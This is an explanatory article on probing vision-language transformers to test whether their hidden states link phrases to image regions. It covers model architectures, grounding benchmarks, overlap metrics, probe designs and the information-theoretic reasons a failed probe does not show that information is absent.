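# Probing Vision-Language Transformers for Links Between Phrases and Image Regions, and What Failed Probes Show

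## Phrases, image regions and the models that connect them

Phrase grounding is the task of matching a phrase in a text to the region of an image that it refers to. The object or region a phrase refers to is its referent. When each phrase describes exactly one object, researchers also call the task referring expression comprehension. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text together as input, and nearly all current ones use the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) lists captioning, question answering and the control of web browsers and phones among the applications that rely on grounding. Without grounding, a model can produce a plausible sentence about an image that matches nothing in the image.

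When a model receives a photograph of two dogs on a lawn and the phrase "the dog on the left", we can ask three separate questions. Can the model point to the correct dog when a user asks? Do its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, encode which dog the phrase refers to? Does the model use that information?

The answers to these questions can differ. A model might point to the correct dog only because that dog is larger and the model was trained in a way that favoured large objects. Its activations might hold the correct answer while its output depends on something else. Some models cannot output a location, so they fail the first test whatever their activations contain. Researchers answer the first question by prompting the model and checking its reply. They mostly answer the second by training probes, which are small classifiers that take the activations as input.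 To answer the third, they intervene on the model by switching off or altering part of it and see whether the output changes.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on a list of vectors. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a starting vector. The image adds one vector for each piece of the picture. Each layer takes in the whole list and returns an updated list of the same length. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, and a hidden state that represents a piece of the image is called an image token.

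Information moves between tokens through attention. For token *i*, an attention head computes a positive weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* for every token *j* that *i* has access to, and these weights sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *V* *h<sub>j</sub>*, where *h<sub>j</sub>* is the hidden state of token *j* and *V* is a matrix learned in training, and the layer adds the result to the state of token *i*. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at the word "dog" no longer represents only that word, and may include information about the word "left" and the two animals in the photograph.

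In a transformer encoder, every token can use information from every other token, but in a language model that generates text, a token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. When image tokens come first in the input to such a model, they therefore cannot use information from the text that follows.

### Four ways to feed an image to a transformer

The first widely used vision-language transformers took their image tokens from an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around the objects it detects. The transformer receives one vector per box, together with the box's coordinates. UNITER and LXMERT, both from 2019, work this way. In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class UNITER as single-stream, because one encoder processes words and regions together from the start, and LXMERT as dual-stream. *Interpretable Neural Computation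 for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes LXMERT's three encoders: one for the words, one for the objects and their relations, and a third in which the words and objects attend to each other.

These models ground a phrase by choosing from a list of boxes. The detector has already found both dogs, and the model only has to match the phrase to one of the boxes. But as Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out, the detector's fixed set of categories limits what the list can contain. The detector's labels are also noisy. Sim and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which labels from a detector of this kind agreed with human labels only 38% of the time.

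ViLT, which Kim, Son and Kim introduced in 2021, does not use an object detector. It cuts the image into square patches, 32 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a vector with a single linear map, and processes patches and words in one encoder. Each image token therefore represents a fixed square. A dog covers many squares, and one square may contain part of a dog and part of the lawn, so the model itself has to determine which squares belong together.

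BLIP-2, from 2023, places a compressor called the Q-Former between an image encoder and a language model. The Q-Former is a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors. Each query attends to all the patch vectors, and only the 32 resulting vectors go on to the language model. None of them corresponds to a fixed place in the image. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report the criticism that such compressors can reduce an image to something like a bag of words and lose the spatial relations. Without those relations, a model could not pick out "the dog on the left", even if the compressed vectors still recorded that there were two dogs.

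Most current models use a simpler design, which converts patch vectors into the format of word vectors and puts them straight into a language model, usually ahead of the text. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It joins each group of four neighbouring patches and passes the group through a two-layer network, so that one image token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A photograph of 672 by 448 pixels yields 1,536 patches and 384 image tokens. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version has 28 layers, and each hidden state holds 3,584 numbers. Across all layers, the image tokens of this photograph have about 38.5 million numbers, and anyone looking for the referent in them must first decide which layers and tokens to examine.

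InternVL3.5, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, follows the same plan. It splits a large image into tiles, represents each tile with 1,024 tokens, and compresses these to 256 before passing them to the language model (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *InternVL3.5*, 2025). A faster variant compresses some tiles to 64 tokens, which gives those tiles a coarser grid.

If the photograph comes before the text in the list, its image tokens cannot use information from the phrase. Their hidden states are the same whether the user goes on to write "the dog on the left" or "the dog on the right", and only the tokens of the phrase and those after it can combine information from the words and the image. UNITER and ViLT have no such restriction. In these models, the hidden state of an image region can change with the phrase, so it could in principle mark the region as the one the phrase refers to.

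The designs also differ in whether a user can ask the model for a box. Qwen2.5-VL writes the corners of a box as ordinary digits. Its developers trained it to do this on boxes and points paired with referring expressions from public and proprietary sources. UNITER, LXMERT and ViLT do not generate coordinates, so researchers have to add a component on top of the model or train it further to learn whether it grounds a phrase.

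### Labelled phrases

Testing whether a model links phrases to image regions requires images in which people have marked what the phrases refer to. Flickr30k Entities links noun phrases in photo captions to boxes in the photos. In a caption such as "two dogs chase a ball across the grass", it would link "two dogs", "a ball" and "the grass" each to its own box or boxes. Many of the phrases in the dataset name a kind of thing that appears only once in the picture, so a model can find the right region from the noun alone.

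RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg put more weight on telling similar objects apart. All three use photographs from the COCO collection and pair a description with the box around one object. The descriptions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game in which one player describes a marked object and the other has to find it. RefCOCO+ bans location words, so "the dog on the left" could appear in RefCOCO but not in RefCOCO+. The sample phrases in the table below come from *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The figures come from *Ref-Adv* (2026), in which Dong, Yang and colleagues measured the validation and test portions of each set and ran the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on them. A distractor is another object of the same category as the referent.

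| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample phrase | "giraffe on left" | "giraffe with lowered head" | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |
| Average length in words | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Average distractors per image | 3.99 | 3.96 | 1.64 |
| Accuracy with the real phrase | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy with "the one" as the phrase | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% |

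In the last row, Dong and colleagues replaced every description with the words "the one", which identify nothing, and the model still found the correct object more than a third of the time. People tend to describe large and central things, and a model can learn this pattern from its training data. When they shuffled the words of each RefCOCO phrase, accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 82.8%. A correct box is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model matched the phrase to the region, and a score on these sets means little until one knows how well a model could do without the phrase. The labels also have faults, and Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit mention typing errors, inaccurate boxes and phrases attached to the wrong object.

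### Measuring overlap

A predicted box almost never exactly matches the true one, so researchers measure how much the two overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the left dog runs from 100 to 300 pixels across and from 200 to 400 pixels down, an area of 40,000 square pixels. A model predicts a box of the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share an area of 150 × 200 = 30,000 and together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 100 pixels, the shared area shrinks to 20,000, the union grows to 60,000, and the IoU drops to 0.33, although the prediction still covers half the dog's box.

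Studies turn these overlaps into a score in several ways. Mean IoU is the average over all test phrases. Accuracy at IoU 0.5 is the share of phrases with an overlap of at least 0.5, so the first prediction above counts as a full success and the second as a failure. The two scores can differ widely. If every box a model draws has an IoU of 0.6, its mean IoU is 0.6 and its accuracy is 100%. If a model draws 60% of its boxes perfectly and misses the rest entirely, its mean IoU is also 0.6, but its accuracy is 60%. In practice the gap is smaller. In *IoU-PD*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a mean IoU of 84.15% and an accuracy of 91.28% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on RefCOCO.

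The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. In *Chain-of-Caption* (2026), the model NVILA-8B scores above 80% at that threshold and below 5% at 0.9. It mostly finds the right object and draws a loose box around it. The lenient threshold is usually more sensible for testing which dog a phrase refers to, provided the dogs stand well apart.

Recall at 1 suits models that rank a list of candidate boxes. It is the share of phrases for which the top-ranked box is correct, normally by the same 0.5 rule. When a model gives exactly one box per phrase, recall at 1 equals accuracy at IoU 0.5. When the candidates come from a detector, the list also limits recall, because no ranking can succeed if none of the boxes overlaps the left dog well enough.

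Even in a direct test, the score depends on how the tester extracts the answer. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* reports scores between 85.4% and 92.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model on the three RefCOCO splits. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model with the prompt and coordinate parser they used for every model, and obtained 67.7%. This gap of around twenty points reflects the procedure more than the model's grasp of phrases. One possible cause is that Qwen2.5-VL expresses positions in the pixels of the actual image, while the shared procedure uses a normalised scale.

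Current models ground ordinary phrases well when prompted in their own format. Wang and colleagues found that the largest InternVL3.5 model averages 92.4% across the RefCOCO family. Current models still often fail on harder phrases. In *FORUM*, Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6 scored 87.8% on the RefCOCO+ validation set but 65.1% on Ref-Adv-s, a public set of 1,142 cases from Dong and colleagues in which every referent has at least two distractors.

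### Probes

These scores don't measure where in the model the answer arises, or whether it is present in a model that cannot output boxes. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the hidden states of a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. They run the frozen model on thousands of labelled images and phrases, save the hidden states, and train the probe to predict, say, which region is the referent. Then they test the probe on images that were not used to train it. Because only the probe learns, a good score on these images is evidence that the hidden states already carried information about the referent, as long as the probe could not have scored as well using only the size or position of the regions.

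Researchers check that last condition against a baseline, a score that a predictor can reach without the information in question, for example by always choosing the largest region. Many studies also add a high-scoring reference, often joint training, in which the model's weights also change to fit the region labels. A probe fails if it scores near its baseline or far below such a reference. The information may then be missing from the hidden states, or it may be there in a form that this probe could not extract.

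## How a phrase-region probe is built

To build a probe for phrase grounding, a researcher has to choose which hidden states the probe reads, what formula turns them into a prediction, what loss trains the probe, and which scores to compare its results with. Getting any of these choices wrong can produce a low score even if the model represents the link between "the dog on the left" and the correct dog. The formula needs the most care, because some common formulas cannot express a match between a phrase and a region.

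### Choosing the states

Vision-language models differ in how their code names layers and formats prompts, so extracting the hidden states can take considerable work. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts them from 16 vision-language models and more than 30 of their variants. The user lists the layers in a configuration file. The toolkit then runs the model on each image and prompt and saves those layers' outputs in a database.

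Disk space is usually too limited to save the activations from every layer. For the 672 by 448 photograph in the earlier example, the image tokens produce 38.5 million numbers across all the layers of Qwen2.5-VL. At two bytes per number, that is 77 megabytes, so ten thousand such photographs would take 770 gigabytes. Saving only one layer for the same photographs would take about 28 gigabytes.

Researchers typically train a separate probe on each of several layers, pick the best layer on validation images and report its score on test images. Probing only the last layer is risky. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. In DINOv2-Large, a transformer that processes only images, the probe did best about 78% of the way through the layers. In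 the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the best layer was only 39% of the way through. In a picture of two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. The position of a patch also became harder to decode near the last layer. A probe for "the car on the left" that reads only the last layer might therefore miss information available a few layers earlier.

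The choice of phrase token also matters. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the state at "dog" in "the dog on the left" can include information from "the dog" but not from "on the left", which comes later. The state at the last token can draw on the whole phrase. Another option is to average over tokens. Sheta and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an image and a question, and a small neural network trained on the resulting vector answered many questions about the colour, shape or material of objects almost perfectly for Qwen2-VL. But averaging discards the order of the tokens, so the vector preserves an object's location only if the individual states encode it.

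### Four formulas

Let *t* be the hidden state of the phrase and *v<sub>j</sub>* the hidden state of image region *j*. The table shows four ways to make a prediction from these states. The last column gives the number of parameters each probe would need to learn on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions.

| Probe | Formula | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Box regression | *box* = *Wz* + *c* | 14,340 |
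| Linear score | *s<sub>j</sub>* = *w* · *v<sub>j</sub>* + *b* | 3,585 |
| Pair score | *s<sub>j</sub>* = (*At*) · (*Bv<sub>j</sub>*) | 917,504 |
| Attention sum | *s<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>h</sub> *w<sub>h</sub>* *a<sub>h</sub>*(*t*, *j*) | 784 |

Box regression predicts the four coordinates of a box from one vector *z*, which may be a single state, an average of states or several concatenated states. *Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the query vectors of the Q-Former. Box regression needs no list of candidate regions, so it suits models whose image tokens do not correspond to fixed places in the image.

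The linear score gives each region a number based on that region's state, and the probe predicts the region with the highest number. The simplest way to include the phrase as well is to add a second term, which gives *s<sub>j</sub>* = *u* · *t* + *w* · *v<sub>j</sub>* + *b*.

The pair score is the inner product of the phrase and region states after two learned matrices, *A* and *B*, project them into a shared space. The count in the table assumes that this space has 128 dimensions. The score expands to a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one number from the phrase state by one from the region state. The optimal-transport probe in *From What to Which* (Corradini, Gallegati and colleagues, 2026) builds on an inner product of this kind.

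Instead of using the hidden states directly, the attention sum uses the weight *a<sub>h</sub>*(*t*, *j*) that attention head *h* assigns to region *j* when it updates the phrase token, and learns one coefficient per head. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which gives 784 coefficients. Each head computes its attention weights from inner products between projected states, so the attention sum also involves multiplication, but only the multiplication the model already performs. If no head weights regions by how well they match the phrase, the attention sum will fail even where a pair score on the same states would succeed.

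### Adding and multiplying

A small example shows why a probe that only adds cannot match phrases to regions. Suppose a phrase contains either "dog" or "cat", and a region shows either a dog or a cat. Let *p* be +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let *r* be +1 if the region shows a dog and −1 if it shows a cat. The phrase and region match when *pr* = +1.

An additive probe computes *s* = α*p* + β*r* + γ and answers "match" when *s* is positive. To get both matching cases right, it needs

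α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0.

The sum of these two inequalities is 2γ > 0, so γ must be positive. To get both mismatches right, it needs

α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0,

and their sum is 2γ < 0, so γ must be negative. No choice of weights meets all four conditions. Three out of four is possible, for example with α = β = 1 and γ = −1, as the table shows.

| Phrase | Region | Correct answer | *p* + *r* − 1 | *pr* |
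|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | match | +1 | +1 |
| dog | cat | no match | −1 | −1 |
| cat | dog | no match | −1 | −1 |
| cat | cat | match | −3 (wrong) | +1 |

The additive probe does worse than three out of four when it has to choose between regions. In a photograph with one dog and one cat, its score for the dog exceeds its score for the cat by 2β, whatever the phrase is. If β is positive, the probe picks the dog for both "dog" and "cat". If the two phrases are equally common, it is right half the time, the same as chance.

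The same holds for real hidden states with thousands of numbers. If the score is *u* · *t* + *w* · *v<sub>j</sub>* + *b*, the difference between the scores of regions *j* and *k* is *w* · (*v<sub>j</sub>* − *v<sub>k</sub>*), because the phrase term *u* · *t* cancels. It still cancels if deep neural networks replace the two linear terms, as long as one network takes only the phrase as input, the other takes only the region, and the probe adds their outputs. Such a probe ranks the regions identically for every phrase unless the region states themselves change with the phrase.

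A linear probe can succeed if the model has already done the multiplication. Suppose a layer compares the phrase with each region and writes the result, *m* = *pr*, into the region's state. The probe can then get all four cases right by putting its weight on *m*. A linear single-state probe therefore tests whether the model has already computed the match and stored it in a form that a weighted sum can extract, while a pair probe tests only whether the match can be computed from the two states.

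Box regression has the same limitation. Imagine a photograph with a brown dog centred 100 pixels from the left edge and a black dog centred at 500. The vector *z* contains both positions, and also a number *q* that is 1 if the phrase says "the brown dog" and 0 if it says "the black dog". The correct horizontal position is

*x*<sub>black</sub> + *q*(*x*<sub>brown</sub> − *x*<sub>black</sub>),

which multiplies *q* by a difference of positions. A linear layer can't compute this product. If the phrases mention the two colours equally often and colour has nothing to do with position, the linear prediction with the smallest squared error is the midpoint. The probe would centre its box at 300 pixels, on the grass between the dogs, although *z* held everything needed to find the right one.

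### When the probe does the matching

The pair probe avoids these failures, but it may do the matching itself. A phrase state might encode only the word "dog" and a region state only the look of a dog, without the model ever having linked the two. With enough labelled examples, a pair probe can still learn which words go with which appearances and score well.

A probe can be trained to match phrases to image regions even when the two models supplying the vectors have never exchanged information. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2021) took the states of nouns in photo captions from language models trained only on text, such as BERT, and the region vectors from a separate object detector. Their probe, a small recurrent network followed by a linear layer, mapped each noun's state to a vector and ranked about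 a thousand image regions by their inner product with it. They tested the probe on 200 kinds of objects absent from its training data.

With BERT, the top-ranked region showed the right kind of object 88.1% of the time, against 6.0% for random choice. It was the exact region that belonged to the caption 12.0% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. BERT had no access to images, so the probe must have learned the link between words and regions. GloVe, a much simpler method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reached 87.3% on kinds of objects but only 5.1% on exact regions. The rest of the caption seems to matter more for finding a particular dog than for finding any dog, which takes little more than the word "dog".

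This result makes a successful pair probe weaker evidence that a vision-language model links phrases to regions. Running the same probe on a text-only model and a separate detector helps show how much the vision-language model adds. Ilharco and colleagues found that models trained on images and text together, including LXMERT, were only slightly better than the text-only models at finding the exact region.

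Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose models whose states already mixed image and text. With separate image and text vectors, the probe would have had to combine the two itself, and they thought this would make comparisons between models impossible to interpret. The drawback is that a linear layer on the mixed states can miss a match that the model did not compute.

A high score from a linear single-state probe is good evidence that the model has connected the phrase and region, provided the probe clearly beats a baseline that ignores the phrase. A low score is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. With a pair probe, a high score could mean that either the model or the probe made the connection. A low score from a pair probe is stronger evidence that the states lack the information than a low score from a linear single-state probe, if the pair probe had enough training data.

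### Image tokens that come before the phrase

A single-state probe on the image tokens must fail in models that process the image before the text and use causal attention, which prevents a token from drawing on later ones. The phrase comes after the image, so the image tokens contain no information about it at any layer, whatever the model has learned.

Suppose a test pairs the same photograph of a dog and a cat with the phrase "the dog" and then with "the cat". A probe that reads only the image tokens gets the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and is right at most once. If an image contains five objects and the test has one phrase for each, the probe gets at most one in five right. Adding a phrase term to the scores makes no difference, because it raises or lowers every region's score equally.

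A probe on the image tokens of a causal model can beat random choice by learning which objects people tend to describe. Qwen2.5-VL itself found the correct object in more than a third of cases when the phrase was just "the one". If such a probe scores above chance, it has learned which objects are prominent, and its failure to do better is not evidence that the model cannot ground phrases.

The match has to arise at the phrase tokens or later, so a researcher can try to predict the box from the last token of the phrase, use a pair probe on phrase and image tokens, or read the attention from the phrase to the image. Corradini and colleagues use the causal restriction to test whether the state of a noun already identifies the referent before the model has generated a modifier such as "left".

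Other models, such as ViLT and UNITER, let image tokens use the prompt. In the Q-Former, as Pantazopoulos and colleagues describe it, the query vectors also draw on the input text. PaliGemma, Google's 2024 model, generates text one token at a time but allows full attention among all image and prompt tokens. For these models, a single-state probe on the image side is a meaningful test. In a causal model, putting the phrase before the image also lets the image tokens use it, although a model trained mostly on inputs with the image first may not have learned to do so.

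### The same states with different probes

The dog and cat example shows that the formula can determine the result in principle, and the object-binding study by Li and colleagues shows how much it matters on real hidden states. The study involved no phrases, but the task has the same structure, since the probe must determine whether two states belong together.

Li and colleagues divided photographs of everyday scenes into a grid of 37 by 37 patches. For two patches with states *x* and *y*, their linear probe computed *w* · *x* + *w* · *y*. Their diagonal quadratic probe multiplied each number in *x* by the corresponding number in *y* and took a weighted sum of the products. Their full quadratic probe could include the product of any number in *x* and any number in *y*.

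On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was correct for 90.2% of pairs. Most pairs in the data came from different objects, so always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. A simple threshold on the distance between the two vectors reached 77.2%. From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe beat all the alternatives, and the linear probe did significantly worse than both quadratic ones. The linear and diagonal probes have the same number of weights and read the same states, so the diagonal probe's advantage comes from multiplying the two vectors' entries rather than from its size.

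A linear probe of this kind cannot compare the two patches, but it can still learn to give higher scores to patches of sky or wall. Such patches belong to large areas, so a random second patch is fairly likely to belong to the same area.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the formula on a different task in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their images contained 18 coloured shapes, and the probe had to identify which of 64 colour-shape combinations were present. Its only input was DINOv2-Large's summary vector for the whole image. The table gives the share of a trivial baseline's errors that each probe removed. The last column shows how much information each probe recovered about which colour went with which shape, beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes were present.

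| Probe | Errors removed | Pairing information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | 63.0% | 37.9% |
| Four-layer network | 64.4% | 42.4% |

The linear probe recovered colours and shapes from the vector but almost nothing about how they go together. The quadratic probe recovered a substantial amount of this information from the same vector, so the linear probe had missed information that was there. The four-layer network had about 46 times as many weights as the quadratic probe but did little better, so the linear probe was again limited mainly by its lack of multiplication.

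This quadratic probe multiplied numbers within a single state. A single-state probe whose formula allows products can therefore also do some of the matching itself, and only a linear one requires the model to have stored the finished answer. Huang and colleagues also tried a probe that read all the image tokens and learned which ones to focus on, and it removed 96.8% of the errors. That probe read different states and used a different formula, so the improvement cannot be credited to either change alone.

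The captions "a dog to the left of a cat" and "a cat to the left of a dog" contain the same words. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that a score gives both captions the same value for every image if it compares each word separately with the image and ignores word order. This holds even if the score uses multiplication, and however good the underlying features are. CLIP's usual score depends on word order, so the proof does not cover it, but it ranked the correct caption higher only 49.6% of the time on a balanced set of left and right relations. The researchers then replaced the score without changing the model. They located the patches that matched each noun, computed the centre of each group and subtracted one position from the other. Swapping the nouns reverses the sign of the difference, and this score recovered the direction much better without any training.

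A pair probe for phrase grounding scores one region at a time, so it can pick out "the dog to the left of the cat" only if the hidden state for the dog's region already includes information about where the cat is.

### Losses and baselines

The loss measures how wrong the probe's predictions are during training. For box regression, Pantazopoulos and colleagues combined two common losses. One adds up the absolute errors in the coordinates. The other uses generalised IoU, because ordinary IoU is zero for every box that misses the target, however near or far it is. Generalised IoU starts from ordinary IoU and subtracts the share of the smallest box enclosing both the prediction and the target that neither covers. For the earlier example of a 200 by 200 pixel box around the left dog, a prediction of the same size 300 pixels too far to the right has a generalised IoU of −0.2. At 400 pixels it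 drops to −0.33, so the loss still decreases as the box moves closer.

Training a probe to rank regions usually involves converting its scores into probabilities. The probability of region *j* is exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct region's probability. In an additive probe, the phrase term multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and cancels out, so training with this loss never changes the weights on the phrase.

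The wrong candidates in the denominator determine what the probe has to learn. Ilharco and colleagues used the other regions in each batch of 3,072 examples, and most of these regions came from other images and showed other kinds of objects. Given the phrase "the dog on the left", a probe can greatly lower this loss by learning what dogs look like. To learn what "on the left" means, it also needs wrong candidates that show other dogs in the same photograph.

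A probe that instead gives a yes-or-no answer for each pair can score well by always predicting "no", because mismatches usually outnumber matches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a follow-up to the object-binding study, Singal (2026) trained on equal numbers of matches and mismatches and used a measure that does not depend on the threshold between yes and no.

The baselines should cover everything the probe could exploit without matching the phrase to the region. Random choice is the weakest baseline. A linear score on regions alone is more useful because, when the region states don't depend on the phrase, it measures how well a predictor can do from size, position and prominence. Many studies also train the probe on scrambled labels as a control task.

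Pair probes also need baselines for closeness and similarity. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the quadratic probe on images with two identical blobs to predict which patches belonged to the same blob. They then shuffled the patches within each blob's area, which broke up its continuous outline. The probe did worse than it had on intact blobs but still scored far above the 50.1% baseline, so it must have relied partly on other cues, such as how close together the patches were.

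Singal found a similar dependence in photographs. For two patches of the same object, the average probability that a quadratic probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.69 for close neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen steps apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. With a simple measure of similarity between the states, that gap was only about 5 to 6 points.

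For "the dog on the left", the equivalent error is to select the other dog. A researcher can check for this error by giving the same probe only the word "dog" and comparing the two scores on images with several dogs. If the full phrase scores no better than the noun, the probe has matched only the kind of object and has not found the referent.

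## What a low probe score can mean

Early probing researchers often took a low score to mean that the information was missing. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in a 2018 study of recurrent networks that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state" (quoted in Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). Adi and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion in 2017, but allowed that the property might be encoded in a form that was not useful. Current guidance rejects this inference, mainly on information-theoretic grounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists it among the inappropriate uses of probing.

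### The information argument

Let *X* be the input (an image and a phrase), *Y* the referent and *Z* all the hidden states that the model computes from *X*. The mutual information between the states and the referent is

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the referent before seeing the states and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a photograph with five equally likely candidates, *H*(*Y*) is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits.

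Unless the phrase is ambiguous, the image and the phrase together determine the referent, so the input contains all 2.32 bits. Computation cannot add to this amount. By the data-processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*) for any states *Z* computed from *X*. But if no two inputs produce the same states, one could in principle recover the input from the states. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the two quantities are equal.

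Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this for BERT and sentences in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that no two sentences share the same vectors, which they considered a mild assumption because real-valued vectors coincide with probability zero. Images contain far more data than sentences, but the states of current models are also large. In Qwen2.5-VL, each image token corresponds to a square of 28 by 28 pixels. With three 8-bit colour values per pixel, the square takes up 18,816 bits, while the token's 3,584 numbers take up 57,344 bits at two bytes each. The token is therefore large enough to store its square three times, although training may not lead the network to keep an exact copy.

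The argument applies to the complete set of states, but a subset can lack the answer. For example, if a causal model processes the image before the phrase, its image tokens contain nothing about the phrase. A compressor or an object detector can also lose information before the language model receives it. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of real computers, which can round small differences away.

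The argument also applies to the raw pixels and words, and to a network with random weights if that network loses no information, which is more than most researchers want it to cover. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. They suggested studying how easily a probe can extract the information instead, and noted that nobody had a satisfactory definition of ease.

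A real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. If the probe assigns probability *q*(*y* | *z*) to the correct region, its average loss −log<sub>2</sub> *q*(*y* | *z*) is at least *H*(*Y* | *Z*), so

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − average loss.

With five candidates, a probe with an average loss of 0.5 bits proves that the states contain at least 1.82 bits about the referent. A loss of 2.2 bits proves only that they contain at least 0.12 bits, and they may still contain all 2.32. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the same asymmetry for pairs of inputs. Different probe outputs for two inputs prove that the model's states differ, but identical outputs don't prove that the states are the same unless the probe preserves everything in them.

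Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. If every BERT vector is unique, it determines which word it stands for, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as any fixed vector for that word. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but in six of eleven languages BERT did no better than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Their theorem implies that BERT's vectors contained the information, and they attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of learning to extract it from a finite training set.

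### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are nearly worthless. To capture this difference, Xu and colleagues limit the predictor to a family *V*, such as all linear probes, and define

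*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *Z*) = inf<sub>*f* ∈ *V*</sub> E[−log *f*[*z*](*y*)]

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*Z* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | ∅) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *Z*).

Here *f*[*z*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor *f* assigns to the correct answer *y* given the states *z*. The infimum is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family *V* can approach, and ∅ means that the predictor has no states as input. The usable information *I<sub>V</sub>* is therefore how much the states reduce this lowest loss. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

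The "dog" and "cat" example shows how far mutual information and usable information can differ. Suppose both words and both animals are equally common and occur independently. The phrase value *p* and the region value *r* together determine whether they match, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let *V* contain the additive probes, which use a logistic function to turn α*p* + β*r* + γ into a probability. The best additive probe sets α, β and γ to zero and gives every pair a 50% chance of matching, so the usable information is 0 bits. A family that also includes the product *pr* can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit. An additive probe can still classify three of the four cases correctly, but its higher loss on the fourth outweighs its lower loss on the other three.

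Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as when someone decrypts a message. A layer that writes the product *pr* into the region's state raises the usable information for linear probes from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same. Usable information therefore better describes what a network achieves from one layer to the next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines a conditional version, the usable information that a representation offers beyond some other variable. For phrase grounding, that variable could be the size and position of each region, so that the measure would exclude anything a probe could learn from those alone.

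A failed probe, in these terms, is an estimate from a finite sample that the usable information for one family of probes is low. Xu and colleagues derived a limit on the error of such an estimate. With *N* examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4*R* + 2*B*√(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*).

*R* measures how well the family can fit random noise, and *B* is the largest size that a log probability can have. Setting *B* = 5 means that the probe never gives the correct region a probability below about 0.7%. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is then 0.24. For comparison, full uncertainty among five regions is 1.61 in the same units. The first term adds to the 0.24 and is larger for more flexible families. A more flexible probe can read more kinds of encoding, but it therefore needs more data for an equally reliable estimate. These are worst-case limits, and typical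 errors are smaller.

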